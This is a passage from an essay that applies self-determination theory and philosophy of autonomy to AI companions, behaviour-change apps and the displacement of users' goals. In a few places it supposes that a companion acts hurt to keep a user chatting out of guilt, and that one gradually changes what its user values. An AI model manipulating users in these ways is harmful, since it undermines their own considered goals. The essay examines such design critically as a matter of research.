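# Enjoyment and Endorsement: Does Self-Determination Theory Explain How AI Companions Built for Engagement Displace Users' Goals?

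## The kinds of motivation that self-determination theory distinguishes

Self-determination theory (SDT) is a psychological theory of why people act and persist. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed it from experiments on rewards that Deci began in the early 1970s, and researchers now apply it in schools, clinics, workplaces and sport. One of its central distinctions is between doing something because it is enjoyable and doing it because one values the result. In *Designing for Sustained Motivation*, Alberts, Lyngs and Lukoff (2024) used that distinction to argue that people can enjoy a behaviour-change app while the behaviour it is meant to encourage fades. Something similar may happen with AI companions, conversational AI systems that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support.

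Suppose Paul has moved to a new city for work and let his friendships lapse, and he wants them back. He starts talking to an AI companion in the evenings, partly for company and partly, he tells himself, to get used to talking again. He enjoys the conversations, and they become the part of the day he looks forward to. Five months later he talks to it most nights and has not seen any of his friends. Nobody made him do this. If asked, he would sincerely say that he likes the evenings and that he still wants his friends back.

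The difference between enjoying and valuing may explain how Paul's evenings with the companion replaced his friends, but habit, loneliness or a lack of people to see might explain it just as well. A company can also tune a companion for engagement, which means choosing or training the system by how much people use it. A system tuned this way could become very good at giving Paul pleasant evenings without anyone having checked what he wanted the evenings for.

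### Who uses AI companions

Some AI companions are products built for the purpose, such as Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters. Many people instead use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT as a companion, which makes companion users hard to count. Published figures differ mostly because they are based on different definitions.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots. One in ten used them for emotional support or advice, 4% used them for companionship, and 3% used Character.AI. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes,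 including amusing themselves. Two thirds of this group had used AI for entertainment, but only 20% had turned to it when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. That 20% is about 5% of internet users, close to Pew's 4% for companionship, so the two surveys disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Perhaps one American adult in twenty is in Paul's position.

The practice is more common among young people. Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) that Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion. In most of the countries, those who had such a companion were more likely to rate the relationship as middling than as either good or poor.

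Like Paul, most companion users say they prefer people. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked the companion users in its survey whom they would rather talk to, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI, and 27% valued both about equally. The question was about general preference, so the answers don't show what users do on a given night.

### Reasons for doing the same thing

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) gives the definitions that most later work uses. Intrinsic motivation is doing something "because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable". Extrinsic motivation is doing something because it leads to a separate outcome, such as a wage. This second category is broad enough to include both a prisoner breaking rocks and a doctor sitting up with a patient, so Ryan and Deci divide it into four types according to how willingly the person acts. The example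 of Paul phoning an old friend on a Sunday can illustrate all four.

The least willing type of motivation is external regulation, where a person acts to get a reward or avoid a penalty that somebody else controls. Paul phones because his sister will pester him until he does. In *Brick by Brick*, Ryan and Deci (2019) call this form of motivation very powerful but hard to sustain, because it depends on outside pressure. Paul stops phoning when his sister stops pestering him.

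With introjected motivation, people put pressure on themselves, even when no one is watching. Paul phones his friend because he would feel guilty otherwise, or because he cannot bear to think of himself as a man without friends. His self-esteem depends on the result. Ryan and Deci consider this motive fragile when there are setbacks. If the friend doesn't answer twice, Paul may well take it as a judgment of his worth and stop calling.

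Identified motivation is the first type in which the person acts willingly. Paul phones because he thinks friendship is important, even though the calls are stilted and he would rather watch television. With integrated motivation, he has also reconciled that value with his others. He has thought about how friendship fits with his work and the kind of father he wants to be, and he has given up Sunday overtime to make room for it. Ryan and Deci describe this as "full endorsement", which is close to what philosophers mean when they ask whether a person would stand by a goal on reflection.

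If Paul phones because he likes hearing his friend talk, his motive is intrinsic. He may also have no motive to phone, which Ryan and Deci call amotivation. This can happen because he sees no value in the call. It can also happen because he feels sure he would handle it badly, which seems a likely obstacle for someone who has been out of touch for two years.

The labels apply to reasons for acting, and most intentional behaviour has more than one, as Ryan and Deci (2020) point out in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*. Paul enjoyed his first evenings with the companion (intrinsic motivation) and valued them as practice for real conversation (identified motivation). Nobody could tell the two motives apart by watching him type. Researchers usually separate them by questionnaire, asking how far people agree with statements such as "I do this because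 it's important to me". If the practice motive faded over the five months while the enjoyment stayed, the log of his conversations might look much the same throughout.

### Three needs, and what they do for enjoyment

Ryan and Deci base the types of motivation on the claim that everyone has at least three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense that one's actions are one's own. Competence is the feeling of being effective and able to improve at something. Relatedness is the sense of belonging and connection with others, and it grows where people show each other respect and care.

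Autonomy is the need that readers most often misunderstand, because in ordinary speech the word suggests independence. In SDT, a person can be autonomous while doing a duty or following a parent's wishes, if they do it willingly. Some cross-cultural psychologists have objected that autonomy matters little in societies built around obligation to the group, and Ryan and Deci reply that this objection confuses autonomy with independence. They cite a study by Chen and colleagues with samples from Peru, China, the United States and Belgium, in which satisfaction of each need was independently associated with well-being, regardless of country. These associations do not establish causation, but they are evidence against the idea that the needs are a purely Western concern.

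These needs work more like conditions that make an activity go well than like goals, and people rarely set out to satisfy them directly. Two of SDT's six sub-theories describe how these conditions work.

Cognitive evaluation theory deals with what raises and lowers intrinsic motivation. It grew out of the finding that paying people for something they already found interesting could reduce their interest, whereas telling them they had done well could maintain or increase it. Deci and Ryan explained this by how people interpret the reward. If it feels like a means of controlling them, they see the cause of their action as outside themselves, which lowers their sense of autonomy and, with it, their enjoyment. If it feels like information about how well they are doing, it strengthens their sense of competence and they enjoy the activity more. Threats, surveillance, grades and even a controlling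 tone of voice also lower intrinsic motivation by making people feel controlled, while meaningful choice and having one's point of view taken seriously raise it. The theory holds that competence alone cannot sustain intrinsic motivation, because people also have to feel that they are acting freely. Psychologists have long argued over how reliably rewards reduce intrinsic motivation. Ryan and Deci base their case on several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments.

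The theory also applies to software. Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski found in 2006 that features giving players a sense of autonomy and competence predicted how intrinsically motivated they were to play a video game. A companion has many such features. Paul chooses the subject and can drop it at any time. The companion takes up his point of view and tells him when he has put something well. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 55% of companion users agreed that AI validates their feelings. Cognitive evaluation theory would predict that Paul enjoys his evenings whether or not he ever sees a friend again.

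### How an outside value becomes one's own

Organismic integration theory, the other sub-theory that matters here, deals with extrinsic motivation. It describes internalisation, the process by which a person comes to personally value something they first did for outside reasons. Ryan and Deci regard this as a natural tendency that other people can support or block. In the earlier example, the sister might explain why she worries and let Paul decide whom to phone and when. If the first call then goes tolerably well, he is more likely to come to value the calls himself. If she only nags, he will probably go on phoning to keep her quiet, or give up.

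All three needs matter to this process, but it involves more than meeting them. Ryan and Deci wrote in 2000 that to internalise a value fully, people "must inwardly grasp its meaning and worth". An activity can be enjoyable throughout without requiring people to do this.

According to SDT, internalised motives last. In what Ryan and Deci call a classic demonstration, Pelletier and colleagues followed elite swimmers over time and found that autonomous motives favoured long-term persistence in a sport that involves a lot of tedious training. Alberts and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Ntoumanis and colleagues of health programmes based on SDT. When people's autonomous motivation increased, their health behaviour tended to improve, both at the end of the programme and at a later follow-up. Increases in need satisfaction showed no link with behaviour at either point. Ntoumanis and colleagues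 suggest that need satisfaction may affect behaviour only through autonomous motivation. If the same is true of friendship, Paul's feeling competent and cared for in the evenings gives little reason to expect that he will pick up the phone.

It may not carry over completely to rebuilding friendships, which has to involve other people. The same researchers thought that support for relatedness might help people start a change more than maintain it, particularly when the behaviour, such as healthy eating, does not have to involve others.

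### Present experience and future outcomes

Enjoyment and endorsement also differ in what a person focuses on, as Ryan and Deci explain in a passage of their 2017 book on the theory that Alberts and colleagues quote. In intrinsic motivation, the focus is "on present experience rather than future goals". Someone with internalised motivation focuses more on what the activity will bring about, even if they have fully made the value their own.

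Most worthwhile goals need both. Alberts and colleagues give the example of a violinist who loves playing in an orchestra but does not always love the hours of practice. Friendship also takes effort that isn't always enjoyable. Paul may love having dinner with an old friend, but first he has to send an awkward message, wait several days and quite possibly deal with a cancellation. He will put up with these only because he values the friendship. On any given evening, he can have a good conversation now or send a message that might lead to a dinner in three weeks. He could choose the conversation every night without ever deciding to give up the friendship.

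Ryan and Deci draw the line between controlled and autonomous motives within the extrinsic category, between introjected and identified motivation. Intrinsic, identified and integrated motivation are all autonomous, but the first rests on interest and the other two on a sense of value. Paul's evenings with the companion and his wish to have his friends back are both autonomous, so SDT does not support describing the conflict as one between freedom and control, with the companion on the side of control. If the companion acted hurt whenever he said goodnight and he stayed on out of guilt, his motive would be introjected and the complaint about control would be fair. But that would be a different mechanism and would need its own evidence.

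This makes the problem hard to study with the theory's usual instruments. Researchers often combine the types of motivation into a single score for how autonomous a person is, in which intrinsic motivation ranks highest, above integrated motivation. If Paul had begun by using the companion mainly as practice and ended by using it purely for fun, his score for using it would, if anything, have gone up.

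The types also describe a person's reasons for one activity at a time, so by themselves they do not predict what happens when two activities compete for the same evening. The closest thing to such a prediction is Ryan and Deci's remark that people invest more or less in their activities and goals depending on whether these satisfy or frustrate their needs. On that basis, we would expect Paul to spend more time with the companion if it satisfies his needs and the phone calls do not, but we would have no reason to think that he has come to care less about his friends.

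## Enjoying an app while the behaviour it targets fades

People download apps, wear trackers and install browser extensions to exercise more, learn a language or stop smoking. Alberts and colleagues group all of these as behaviour change technologies. Unlike Paul's companion, which nobody sold to him as a way to get his friends back, these tools are sold as ways to change a particular behaviour. Researchers can count that behaviour, such as steps or gym visits, so it is easier to check with these tools than with companions whether people can enjoy a tool while the behaviour it targets fades.

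### How designers use the theory

Alberts and colleagues studied how researchers who design such tools turn SDT into features. They searched the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, for "self-determination" and got 736 results, but most of those they checked mentioned the theory only in passing. They therefore required "self-determination theory" in the abstract, which left 86 papers, and removed ten items such as posters and workshop proposals. Of the remaining 76, they kept the 15 that applied the theory to the design of a tool people would choose for their own ends. They excluded a system for motivating crowd workers, for example, because it served somebody else's interests. Most of the 15 papers were about health and fitness.

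They drew 50 suggestions for features from these papers, of which 11 were meant to support autonomy, 22 competence and 17 relatedness. To support autonomy, a fitness app might let users set their own weekly step goal. To make older people feel competent, the designers of one drawing programme had its virtual assistant praise every picture, regardless of quality. For relatedness, the most common idea was to have users interact with a robot or digital assistant rather than with other people, and one group of designers suggested that a robot's mere presence would help. Alberts and colleagues doubted that a pleasant exchange with a robot meets the need as belonging to a group or making a loved one happy does, and few of the papers had tested this.

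*Applying self-determination theory to behavior change technologies* (Gerstenberg, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) calls the designers' two broad approaches engagement-focused and internalisation-focused. An engagement-focused tool is fun to use, and people carry out the target behaviour because using the tool involves it. An internalisation-focused tool helps people work out why the behaviour matters to them and fit it into their lives, so that eventually they can do without the tool. In the preprint of their review, Alberts and colleagues put 10 of the 15 papers in the engagement-focused group, but Alberts's 2025 position paper, *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies*, gives the figure as 11. That figure may come from a neighbouring count in the review, of papers that used the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. Either way,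 at least two thirds of the papers relied on making the tool enjoyable. Only one described a tool explicitly meant to help people keep up the behaviour without it. The tool was a grocery-shopping game whose designers hoped players would apply what they learned about nutrition in a real shop.

Alberts and colleagues argue that engagement-focused tools are a weak basis for lasting change. Someone who exercises because an app is fun relies on the app for motivation. The fun may wear off, the company may start charging or shut the app down, or something more entertaining may come along. If the person has not come to value exercise by then, they have little reason to carry on. Alberts and colleagues also warn that, while the app is still fun, people may start to pursue whatever it counts, for instance by waving an arm to add steps on a wearable counter.

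In most of these cases the behaviour fades along with the enjoyment, but in the arm-waving case it fades even though the enjoyment lasts. Paul's situation resembles the arm-waving case, since he looks forward to his evenings as much as ever.

All of this is inferred from the theory. Alberts and colleagues did not measure any fading, and they say only that the tools they reviewed "may fail to cultivate sustained changes in behaviour". The 15 papers they reviewed offer little evidence either way. Six did not test a new tool. Nine tested a new design with users, but in four of those each person used it only once. The other five studies lasted six sessions, one month, three months, six months and two years, and none of the three longest was a randomised trial. The median sample was 35 people. Alberts and colleagues acknowledge that with so few long studies it is hard to know whether making a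 tool enjoyable sustains the behaviour. It is just as hard to know whether helping people internalise the goal would work better.

In one of the reviewed papers, Molina and colleagues argue the opposite. They accept that people may never come to enjoy exercise for itself, but suggest that people who keep using a fitness app for long enough will also keep exercising. This seems right if people don't tire of the app and it does make them exercise.

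### The app, the running and the result

"Enjoying the app" can cover several attitudes. Suppose Paul's sister takes up running with an app that plays her an adventure story and awards her points. She may enjoy the story and the points. She may enjoy running, with or without the app. She may also value the purpose of the running, which is to lower her blood pressure. She can have any of these attitudes without the others.

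They also give her reasons to do different things. If she enjoys only the story, she has a reason to open the app, but she has a reason to run only because the next chapter plays while she runs. If she enjoys running, she will still go out when her phone is broken. If she values lower blood pressure, she has a reason to run on a wet morning when neither the story nor the running appeals to her. But she also has a reason to give up running altogether if she finds that she prefers swimming.

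Usage figures show only whether Paul's sister opens the app. Alberts and colleagues treat falling use as a possible sign of success, citing Lerch and colleagues' finding that people sometimes drop a fitness app because they have joined a gym. They also cite a survey in which people had uninstalled about 53% of health apps within 30 days of downloading them, and some of those people may have had similar reasons. If Paul's sister switches to swimming, she will look like a lost user even though she is doing what she set out to do.

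There is some direct evidence that people can enjoy a technology without valuing it. In *Beyond Intrinsic Motivation*, Bennett and Mekler (2024) surveyed 497 people about technologies they used regularly, asking some to describe one they felt good about and others one they did not. They measured each motive that SDT distinguishes and statistically grouped people with similar answers, which gave five patterns. In one, which they call "hedonic amotivation", people used the technology because they enjoyed it, but with little intention. These people described their use as compulsive and considered it unhealthy. The survey was conducted only once and did not measure what else they had stopped doing, but it does show that someone can score high on intrinsic motivation for using a technology they would rather use less.

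For Paul, the tool is the companion, the behaviour is getting in touch with his friends, and the outcome is having them back. He enjoys the companion and values having friends, but he doesn't enjoy getting in touch with them because he finds the calls stilted.

### When the fun is attached to the behaviour

An experiment with audiobooks comes close to testing what happens when people use their enjoyment of one activity to get themselves to do another. Milkman, Minson and Volpp (2014), in *Holding the Hunger Games Hostage at the Gym*, tested what they call temptation bundling, in which people allow themselves something tempting only while they do something they think they should do. They recruited 226 people at an American university, most of them undergraduates.

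People in two of the three groups chose novels from a list of 82 page-turners, and each received four as audiobooks. For one group, the researchers kept the audiobooks on iPods in a locker at the gym, so people had to go there to listen. For the other, they loaded the audiobooks onto people's own iPods and encouraged them to listen only while exercising. The control group received a $25 bookshop gift card. All three groups got the same reminder that exercise is good for health, and the gym's card readers recorded their visits for nine weeks.

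Milkman and colleagues estimate that people in the control group went to the gym 0.94 times on average in the first week. Those whose novels were in the locker went 51% more often, and those who had the novels on their own iPods went 29% more often, though the latter difference was only marginally significant. Both advantages shrank over time. Over the first seven weeks, the locker group averaged 7.8 visits, the own-iPod group 6.5 and the control group 6.1. In the two weeks after the gym's Thanksgiving closure, the locker group averaged 0.75 and 0.47 visits, slightly fewer than the control group's 0.99 and 0.67. Over the whole nine weeks, the locker group's advantage was no longer statistically significant.

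Few people can have finished their novels, which averaged nearly twelve hours each. Someone with four of them who had been to the gym nine times would still have had most of them left. Milkman and colleagues suggest that the novels lost their appeal while people were away from them, which is what Alberts and colleagues would expect of any behaviour that depends on a pleasant extra. The interruption itself is another possible explanation, because earlier research had found that exercise habits weaken sharply over holidays. The researchers also didn't help any group think through why exercise mattered to them, so we can't tell whether people who valued exercise more would have come back after Thanksgiving.

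The comparison between the two audiobook groups is more relevant to Paul. Both groups had chosen their novels and were advised to save them for exercise. People who could hear the novel only at the gym went more often. For those who could also listen at home, the effect was a little over half as large and may have been due to chance. Paul's situation is like the second group's. He told himself that the conversations with his companion were practice for talking to his friends, but he can have the next one whether or not he has called anyone.

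Many participants seem to have understood this about themselves. At the end of the study, the researchers told everyone that they had a chance of winning an iPod with a novel on it, to use as they liked. They then asked how much each person would pay to have the gym keep the iPod for a month. About 61% offered money to limit their own access in this way, and the average offer was $6.91.

*Pokémon GO* ties the fun even more closely to the behaviour. In this phone game, released in July 2016, players walk to real locations to find cartoon creatures on their screens. Howe, Suharlim and colleagues (2016), in *Gotta catch'em all! Pokémon GO and physical activity among young adults*, surveyed 1,182 Americans aged 18 to 35 whose iPhones had been counting their steps. The 560 players had averaged 4,256 steps a day before they installed the game. In the first week afterwards, they walked about 955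 more steps a day than the trend among non-players predicted, or roughly 11 extra minutes of walking. The gain then shrank, and by the sixth week the estimate was 130 extra steps a day, with a confidence interval from 593 fewer to 853 more.

Howe and colleagues counted time from the day people installed the game and did not account for how much they kept playing. The players may have got bored and stopped, or they may have found ways to play that involved less walking. Only the second would be a case of enjoying the game while the behaviour faded, and we can't tell from the step counts which happened. People chose whether to play, so something else that changed for players that summer could also have affected the result.

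The wider research on the game is more favourable. *Effects of Pokémon GO on Physical Activity and Psychological and Social Outcomes*, a systematic review, covers 27 studies of players' physical activity, 19 of which found a positive effect. In one, players gained 192 steps a day while a comparison group lost 50. In another, players kept up their step counts through the winter while other people's fell. A count of positive results gives little information about how large or lasting the effects were, but the winter finding suggests the gain does not always disappear within six weeks.

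Even where players do walk more, they may be walking only for the game. In a data paper accompanying their study *Does Pokémon Go lead to a more physically active life style?*, Gabbiadini, Sagioglou and Greitemeyer (2018) describe surveying 981 people about how often they played, how active they were overall, and how much of that activity came from the game. People who played more were more active, but the relationship reversed once the researchers controlled for activity that came from the game. They concluded that the game raised activity through the exercise it required and did not reliably change how people behaved in general. A single survey cannot show change over time, but this result is what we would expect if players enjoyed catching the creatures and did not particularly like walking.

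Games built around step goals provide a better test when researchers keep counting steps after the game ends. In the STEP UP trial (Patel and colleagues, 2019), 602 overweight or obese adults wore step trackers, and most of them also played a game with points and levels for 24 weeks. They played with the support of a friend or relative, in teams, or in competition with each other. All three groups walked more during the game than a control group. In the 12 weeks after the game ended, only the people who had competed were still walking significantly more. This result is a little awkward for SDT, because its researchers have often regarded competition as a form of pressure and would probably not have expected its effect to last longest.

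### When people enjoy the behaviour itself

The evidence looks quite different when people enjoy the behaviour itself. In 2012, Teixeira and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of exercise among adults. Ntoumanis and Moller (2025) report in *Self-Determination Theory Informed Research for Promoting Physical Activity* that the review found a trend for identified motivation to better predict taking up exercise and for intrinsic motivation to matter more for keeping it up. Teixeira and colleagues suggested that this is because people think about the benefits when they decide to start, but are more likely to continue if they like what they are doing.

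A reader might take almost the reverse from Alberts and colleagues, that fun brings people in and value keeps them going. The finding is tentative because Teixeira and colleagues mainly counted the studies that found each relationship, without estimating its strength. But they work with the same theory, and their finding suggests that enjoyment matters more in the long run.

Woolley and Fishbach reached a similar conclusion in *Immediate Rewards Predict Adherence to Long-Term Goals* (2017). People who enjoyed pursuing their New Year's resolutions were more likely to be keeping them later on, but how much people cared about the delayed benefits did not predict whether they kept them. The results were much the same for how long people persisted in a single session of studying or exercising, even though people said they did these things mainly for the delayed benefits. Fishbach and Woolley's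 later review of research on work, *The Structure of Intrinsic Motivation*, also describes intrinsic motivation as key to persistence at work.

These results count against the idea that valuing a goal is what keeps people going and that enjoyment is a distraction, but they don't show that valuing is unimportant. Nearly everyone who resolves to exercise thinks exercise matters. If almost everyone in a study rates the goal as highly important, the small differences between their ratings can't predict much, even if hardly anyone would persist without believing the goal was important. Paul's friends matter to him, as old friends do to most people who have lost touch with them, so whether he keeps calling may depend more on how bad the first call is than on how much he values them.

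The enjoyment in these studies also differs from the enjoyment of an app. Fishbach and Woolley describe intrinsically motivated people as experiencing an activity as an end in itself, so that doing it is the same as reaching the goal. That description fits a runner who is absorbed in her running, but it fits less well if she is waiting for the app's next chapter and would happily have it without the run.

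It can be hard to tell whether somebody is enjoying a tool or the behaviour it targets. Milkman and colleagues took all their participants to the gym for a first workout and asked how much they enjoyed it. Among those whose novels were in the locker, people who had enjoyed the workout more got a larger initial benefit, with about 0.21 extra visits a week for each standard deviation of enjoyment. But they had listened to a novel during that workout, so their ratings may reflect the novel, the exercise or both. There was also weak evidence that the novels made the workout itself more pleasant. If so, a good tool could help people come to like the behaviour, and they might keep some of that liking when the tool was gone. There was no sign of this in attendance after Thanksgiving, although two weeks is a short time in which to detect it.

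Enjoying a behaviour and valuing it may also develop together. Gerstenberg and colleagues interviewed ten people aged between 52 and 76 who had osteoarthritis of the knee and had built a lasting exercise routine. Their accounts tended to begin with a diagnosis that took away their sense of control, followed by exercises prescribed by a professional. Over time they made the exercise their own, and by the time of the interviews they found it enjoyable and meaningful. The researchers deliberately sought people who had succeeded, so the interviews cannot show how common this is or whether the enjoyment or the meaning came first. They do suggest that someone who starts exercising under instruction, with a painful knee, can come to both enjoy and value it.

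### What changes when a programme works

Health programmes based on SDT offer larger samples, though most are delivered by people rather than software. A meta-analysis of 73 such programmes by Ntoumanis and colleagues (2021) found that health behaviour improved along with autonomous motivation but not with need satisfaction. More of the programmes dealt with physical activity than with any other behaviour. If the finding is right, we can't predict whether people will exercise more from whether a programme made them feel free, capable and cared for. The finding is the best quantitative support for the distinction Alberts and colleagues draw between a satisfying tool and a lasting change in behaviour.

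The finding does not show that endorsement was responsible, however. An increase in autonomous motivation could mean that people had come to enjoy exercise, to value it, or both. The analysis also compares programmes with one another, and those that raised motivation more may have differed in other ways. People may also become more motivated because their exercise is going well. The finding does support the claim that people's reasons for the behaviour matter more than how satisfied they feel, but it does not show which of the autonomous reasons matters most.

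Other meta-analyses complicate the finding about needs. As Ntoumanis and Moller report, Sheeran and colleagues (2021) analysed 67 studies and found that behaviour changed more when people's autonomous motivation increased and, to a lesser extent, when they came to feel more competent. So satisfying the need for competence, at least, may have some effect. The two groups used different criteria for including studies, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

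The overall effects on behaviour are modest. Ntoumanis and colleagues found an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations at the latest follow-up, and Sheeran and colleagues found 0.23 in an earlier analysis of 56 programmes. Gerstenberg and colleagues note that these figures may be too high because of bias from small studies, and that such programmes tend to improve short-term motivation and need satisfaction more than long-term behaviour.

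Need satisfaction seems to be easier to raise than motivation. In 2019, Gillison and colleagues pooled 74 programmes and found that people's sense of autonomy rose by 0.81 standard deviations and their sense of competence by 0.63, but their autonomous motivation by only 0.41. Manninen and colleagues looked at the types of motivation separately in 38 experiments in exercise classes, sport and physical education. Intrinsic motivation rose by 0.29 and identified motivation by 0.23, but integrated motivation rose by just 0.08, which Ntoumanis and Moller regard as inconsequential. Alberts and colleagues would like apps to build integrated motivation by helping people bring a goal into line with the rest of their values, but the teachers and instructors in these experiments barely raised it, even though they could talk to people face to face.

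The internalisation-focused approach may still be right. The programmes may have been too short, since reconciling a goal with the rest of one's life presumably takes longer than a term of exercise classes. But designers who stopped trying to make a tool enjoyable in order to work on integration would be giving up measurable, if temporary, results for something researchers do not yet know how to produce reliably.

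### A narrower claim

The broad claim is that people who value a goal will persist when people who only enjoy a tool will not. A fair test would give some people a fun app and others an app that helps them work out why they want to exercise, take both apps away, and count everyone's steps a year later. None of the studies described here did this. Those that followed people after the fun stopped had no comparison group that endorsed the goal more strongly, and those that compared enjoyment with importance measured enjoyment of the behaviour rather than the app.

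The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people who enjoy a tool carry out the target behaviour as much as they must to get the enjoyment, and mostly for as long as the enjoyment lasts. The novels in the locker got people to the gym for several weeks, and *Pokémon GO* got them walking for about as long, though the STEP UP trial shows that some of the effect can persist. Enjoying a tool does not necessarily lead people to like the behaviour or care more about its outcome, and their continued use of the tool is poor evidence of either.

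This claim can hold even if enjoyment is the stronger motive. Most people who keep exercising for years seem to like it, and Paul's wish to have his friends back probably won't get him through many calls he dreads. If his evenings with the companion made him a more relaxed talker, they could help him as he hoped, by making the calls less stilted and so easier to repeat.

But Paul also lacks a safeguard built into most exercise games. Someone who keeps enjoying *Pokémon GO* has to keep walking at least a little, because the creatures are outside, whereas Paul can enjoy his companion indefinitely without contacting anyone. And while players are largely walking as they play, Paul spends evenings with the companion when he could have seen a friend.

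## What it is to endorse a goal on reflection, and to have it displaced

Whether those evenings harmed Paul depends on whether he would still want his friends back if he thought about it. Everyone has wishes they would drop after ten minutes' thought, and a companion that displaces one of those does little harm. Since the early 1970s, philosophers of personal autonomy have asked what makes some of a person's desires more truly their own than others, and the founders of SDT have drawn on their answers.

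### Taking sides among one's own desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that craving. Frankfurt used "will" to mean the desire that moves a person to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has what he called a second-order volition.

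Frankfurt illustrated this with three drug addicts who have the same physical dependence. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire of his own, but one he has sided against. The wanton may feel the same conflicting desires but has no view about which should win. Frankfurt added that ordinary adults can be more or less wanton too. The willing addict is glad to have the craving.

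Some companion users resemble the unwilling addict. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) opens with a blogger who fell in love with an AI character without wanting to, chatted for hours without breaks and felt "emotionally hijacked". Paul is harder to classify. Most evenings, he acts on his desire to talk to the companion. He may wish he didn't, or he may be glad he does. Quite possibly he has never asked himself, because each evening he decides only what to do that evening.

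A person can also want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who would like to feel his patients' craving for a drug, to understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. Similarly, Paul might like being the sort of man who misses his friends but not want to contact them. He would say in a survey that his friends matter to him, but if he never called them, he would lose nothing he endorsed.

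Frankfurt demanded very little of the reflection, since he allowed that someone might form a second-order volition capriciously, without thinking seriously about what was at stake. Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory over the next two decades, asked for more. He described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order values. He also wanted the reflection to be free of manipulation. But he put no limit on what a person might end up wanting. He thought an autonomous person could be a saint or a tyrant, and could even choose to live at other people's command.

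In *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006), Ryan and Deci draw on accounts like these and contrast autonomy with regulation "without self-endorsement". But as Holton (2009) points out in *Self-Determination Theory*, a set of lecture notes, Frankfurt was concerned with endorsing one's desires, while Deci and Ryan are concerned with endorsing one's actions. Someone who commits a crime because a kidnapper has their child endorses the desire behind it, to protect the child, but not the crime itself.

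Paul can endorse each evening with the companion as he spends it and still be dismayed by the pattern those evenings form over five months. SDT's questionnaires usually cover reasons for an activity, so they could easily record his endorsement of each evening but miss his dismay at the pattern.

A definition that applies to Paul therefore has to be about goals and cover more than the evening. A person endorses a goal on reflection if they would stand by it after considering it alongside their other goals, with the relevant information. For Paul, that information includes not having seen any of his friends since he started. The definition depends on what he would conclude, so it applies even if he has never considered the goal in this way. In that respect it is looser than integrated motivation, which a person has only after they have actually done so.

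The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out several objections philosophers have raised to theories of this type. One is that "identifying" with a desire may mean only admitting that one has it, which is too weak, or approving of it, which seems too strong, since people are responsible for many traits they don't approve of. Another is that a desire about a desire is still a desire, so if the original desire needs endorsing before it counts as the person's own, the desire about it presumably does too, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment ends the series because the person sees nothing further to ask. Other philosophers look at how the person reached the commitment. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) groups Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele under this procedural approach.

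### Users who value the companionship itself

A companion does not necessarily keep its user from something better. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed 13 people in relationships with AI companions, mostly on general-purpose chatbots, and analysed survey responses from 43. The interviewees' relationships had lasted about ten months on average. Six of the 13 said AI met emotional needs their social circles did not, and five valued having somewhere free of judgment. One called the relationship "the most healing one that I had until now". Five had human partners, and only one of those five had hidden the AI relationship from their spouse.

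None of the 13 had set out to form a romantic relationship with an AI. Some first used it for job applications or work advice, others for writing or role-play. They came to value the relationship after it had begun, as people do with many friendships. Several had also made an effort to learn how language models work, and one had built AI companions for other people. They seem to meet the definition's requirement for relevant information better than most people do when they fall in love.

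If such a user spends fewer evenings at the pub, their goals need not have been displaced, because the companion serves a goal they endorse. It may serve other goals too, as one interviewee said the relationship had helped them to be more social with people. But Lee and colleagues recruited from companion communities and from TikTok accounts about AI companionship, where people who regret their companion relationships are unlikely to be found. The interviews show that users can endorse a companion on reflection, but they are weak evidence of how common this is.

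Some philosophers would still object, on a stricter view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people are not autonomous while they live under constraints that others control, even if they accepted those constraints freely. A company can alter a companion overnight, and Lee and colleagues found users who felt that safety restrictions had "lobotomized" or "censored" theirs. The company's power over users is a good reason to worry. But if that power also meant users could not endorse the relationship, it would be hard to see how anyone could endorse a job or a rented home, since employers and landlords control constraints too.

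### Goals held out of guilt

Suppose Nadia's parents expect her to marry. She goes on dates she doesn't enjoy, and when she skips a month she feels she has let everyone down. Then she starts talking to an AI companion and stops dating. If asked, she says she "really should" get back to dating.

SDT would class her reason for dating as introjected, because she dates to escape guilt. If she thought it over away from her parents, she might well find that she had never wanted to marry. In that case, the companion has replaced an activity without displacing a goal she endorsed, and someone who measured harm by counting her dates would wrongly conclude that it had harmed her.

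A person who thinks "I should" may still endorse the goal. Deci and Ryan have treated such thoughts as signs that people are pressuring themselves, but Holton doubts this. A parent may feel that they have to look after their child without feeling that the demand comes from outside, just as Martin Luther felt that he had to act on his faith. Holton suspects that people's belief about where the obligation comes from is what undermines self-determination.

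Guilt can also be a sign that a person values something. Paul feels bad about not calling partly because he cares about his friends. To find out whether he endorses the goal, one could ask him if he would still want to call if nobody would ever know or mind whether he did. Nadia would probably feel relieved to imagine the same thing.

### When the companion has changed what the user wants

So far, the user's own considered view has settled the matter. It can't do so as easily if the companion helped to form it. Suppose that after two years Paul says, calmly and on reflection, that old friends are overrated and that he is happier as he is, though he would have been appalled by this view when he first opened the app.

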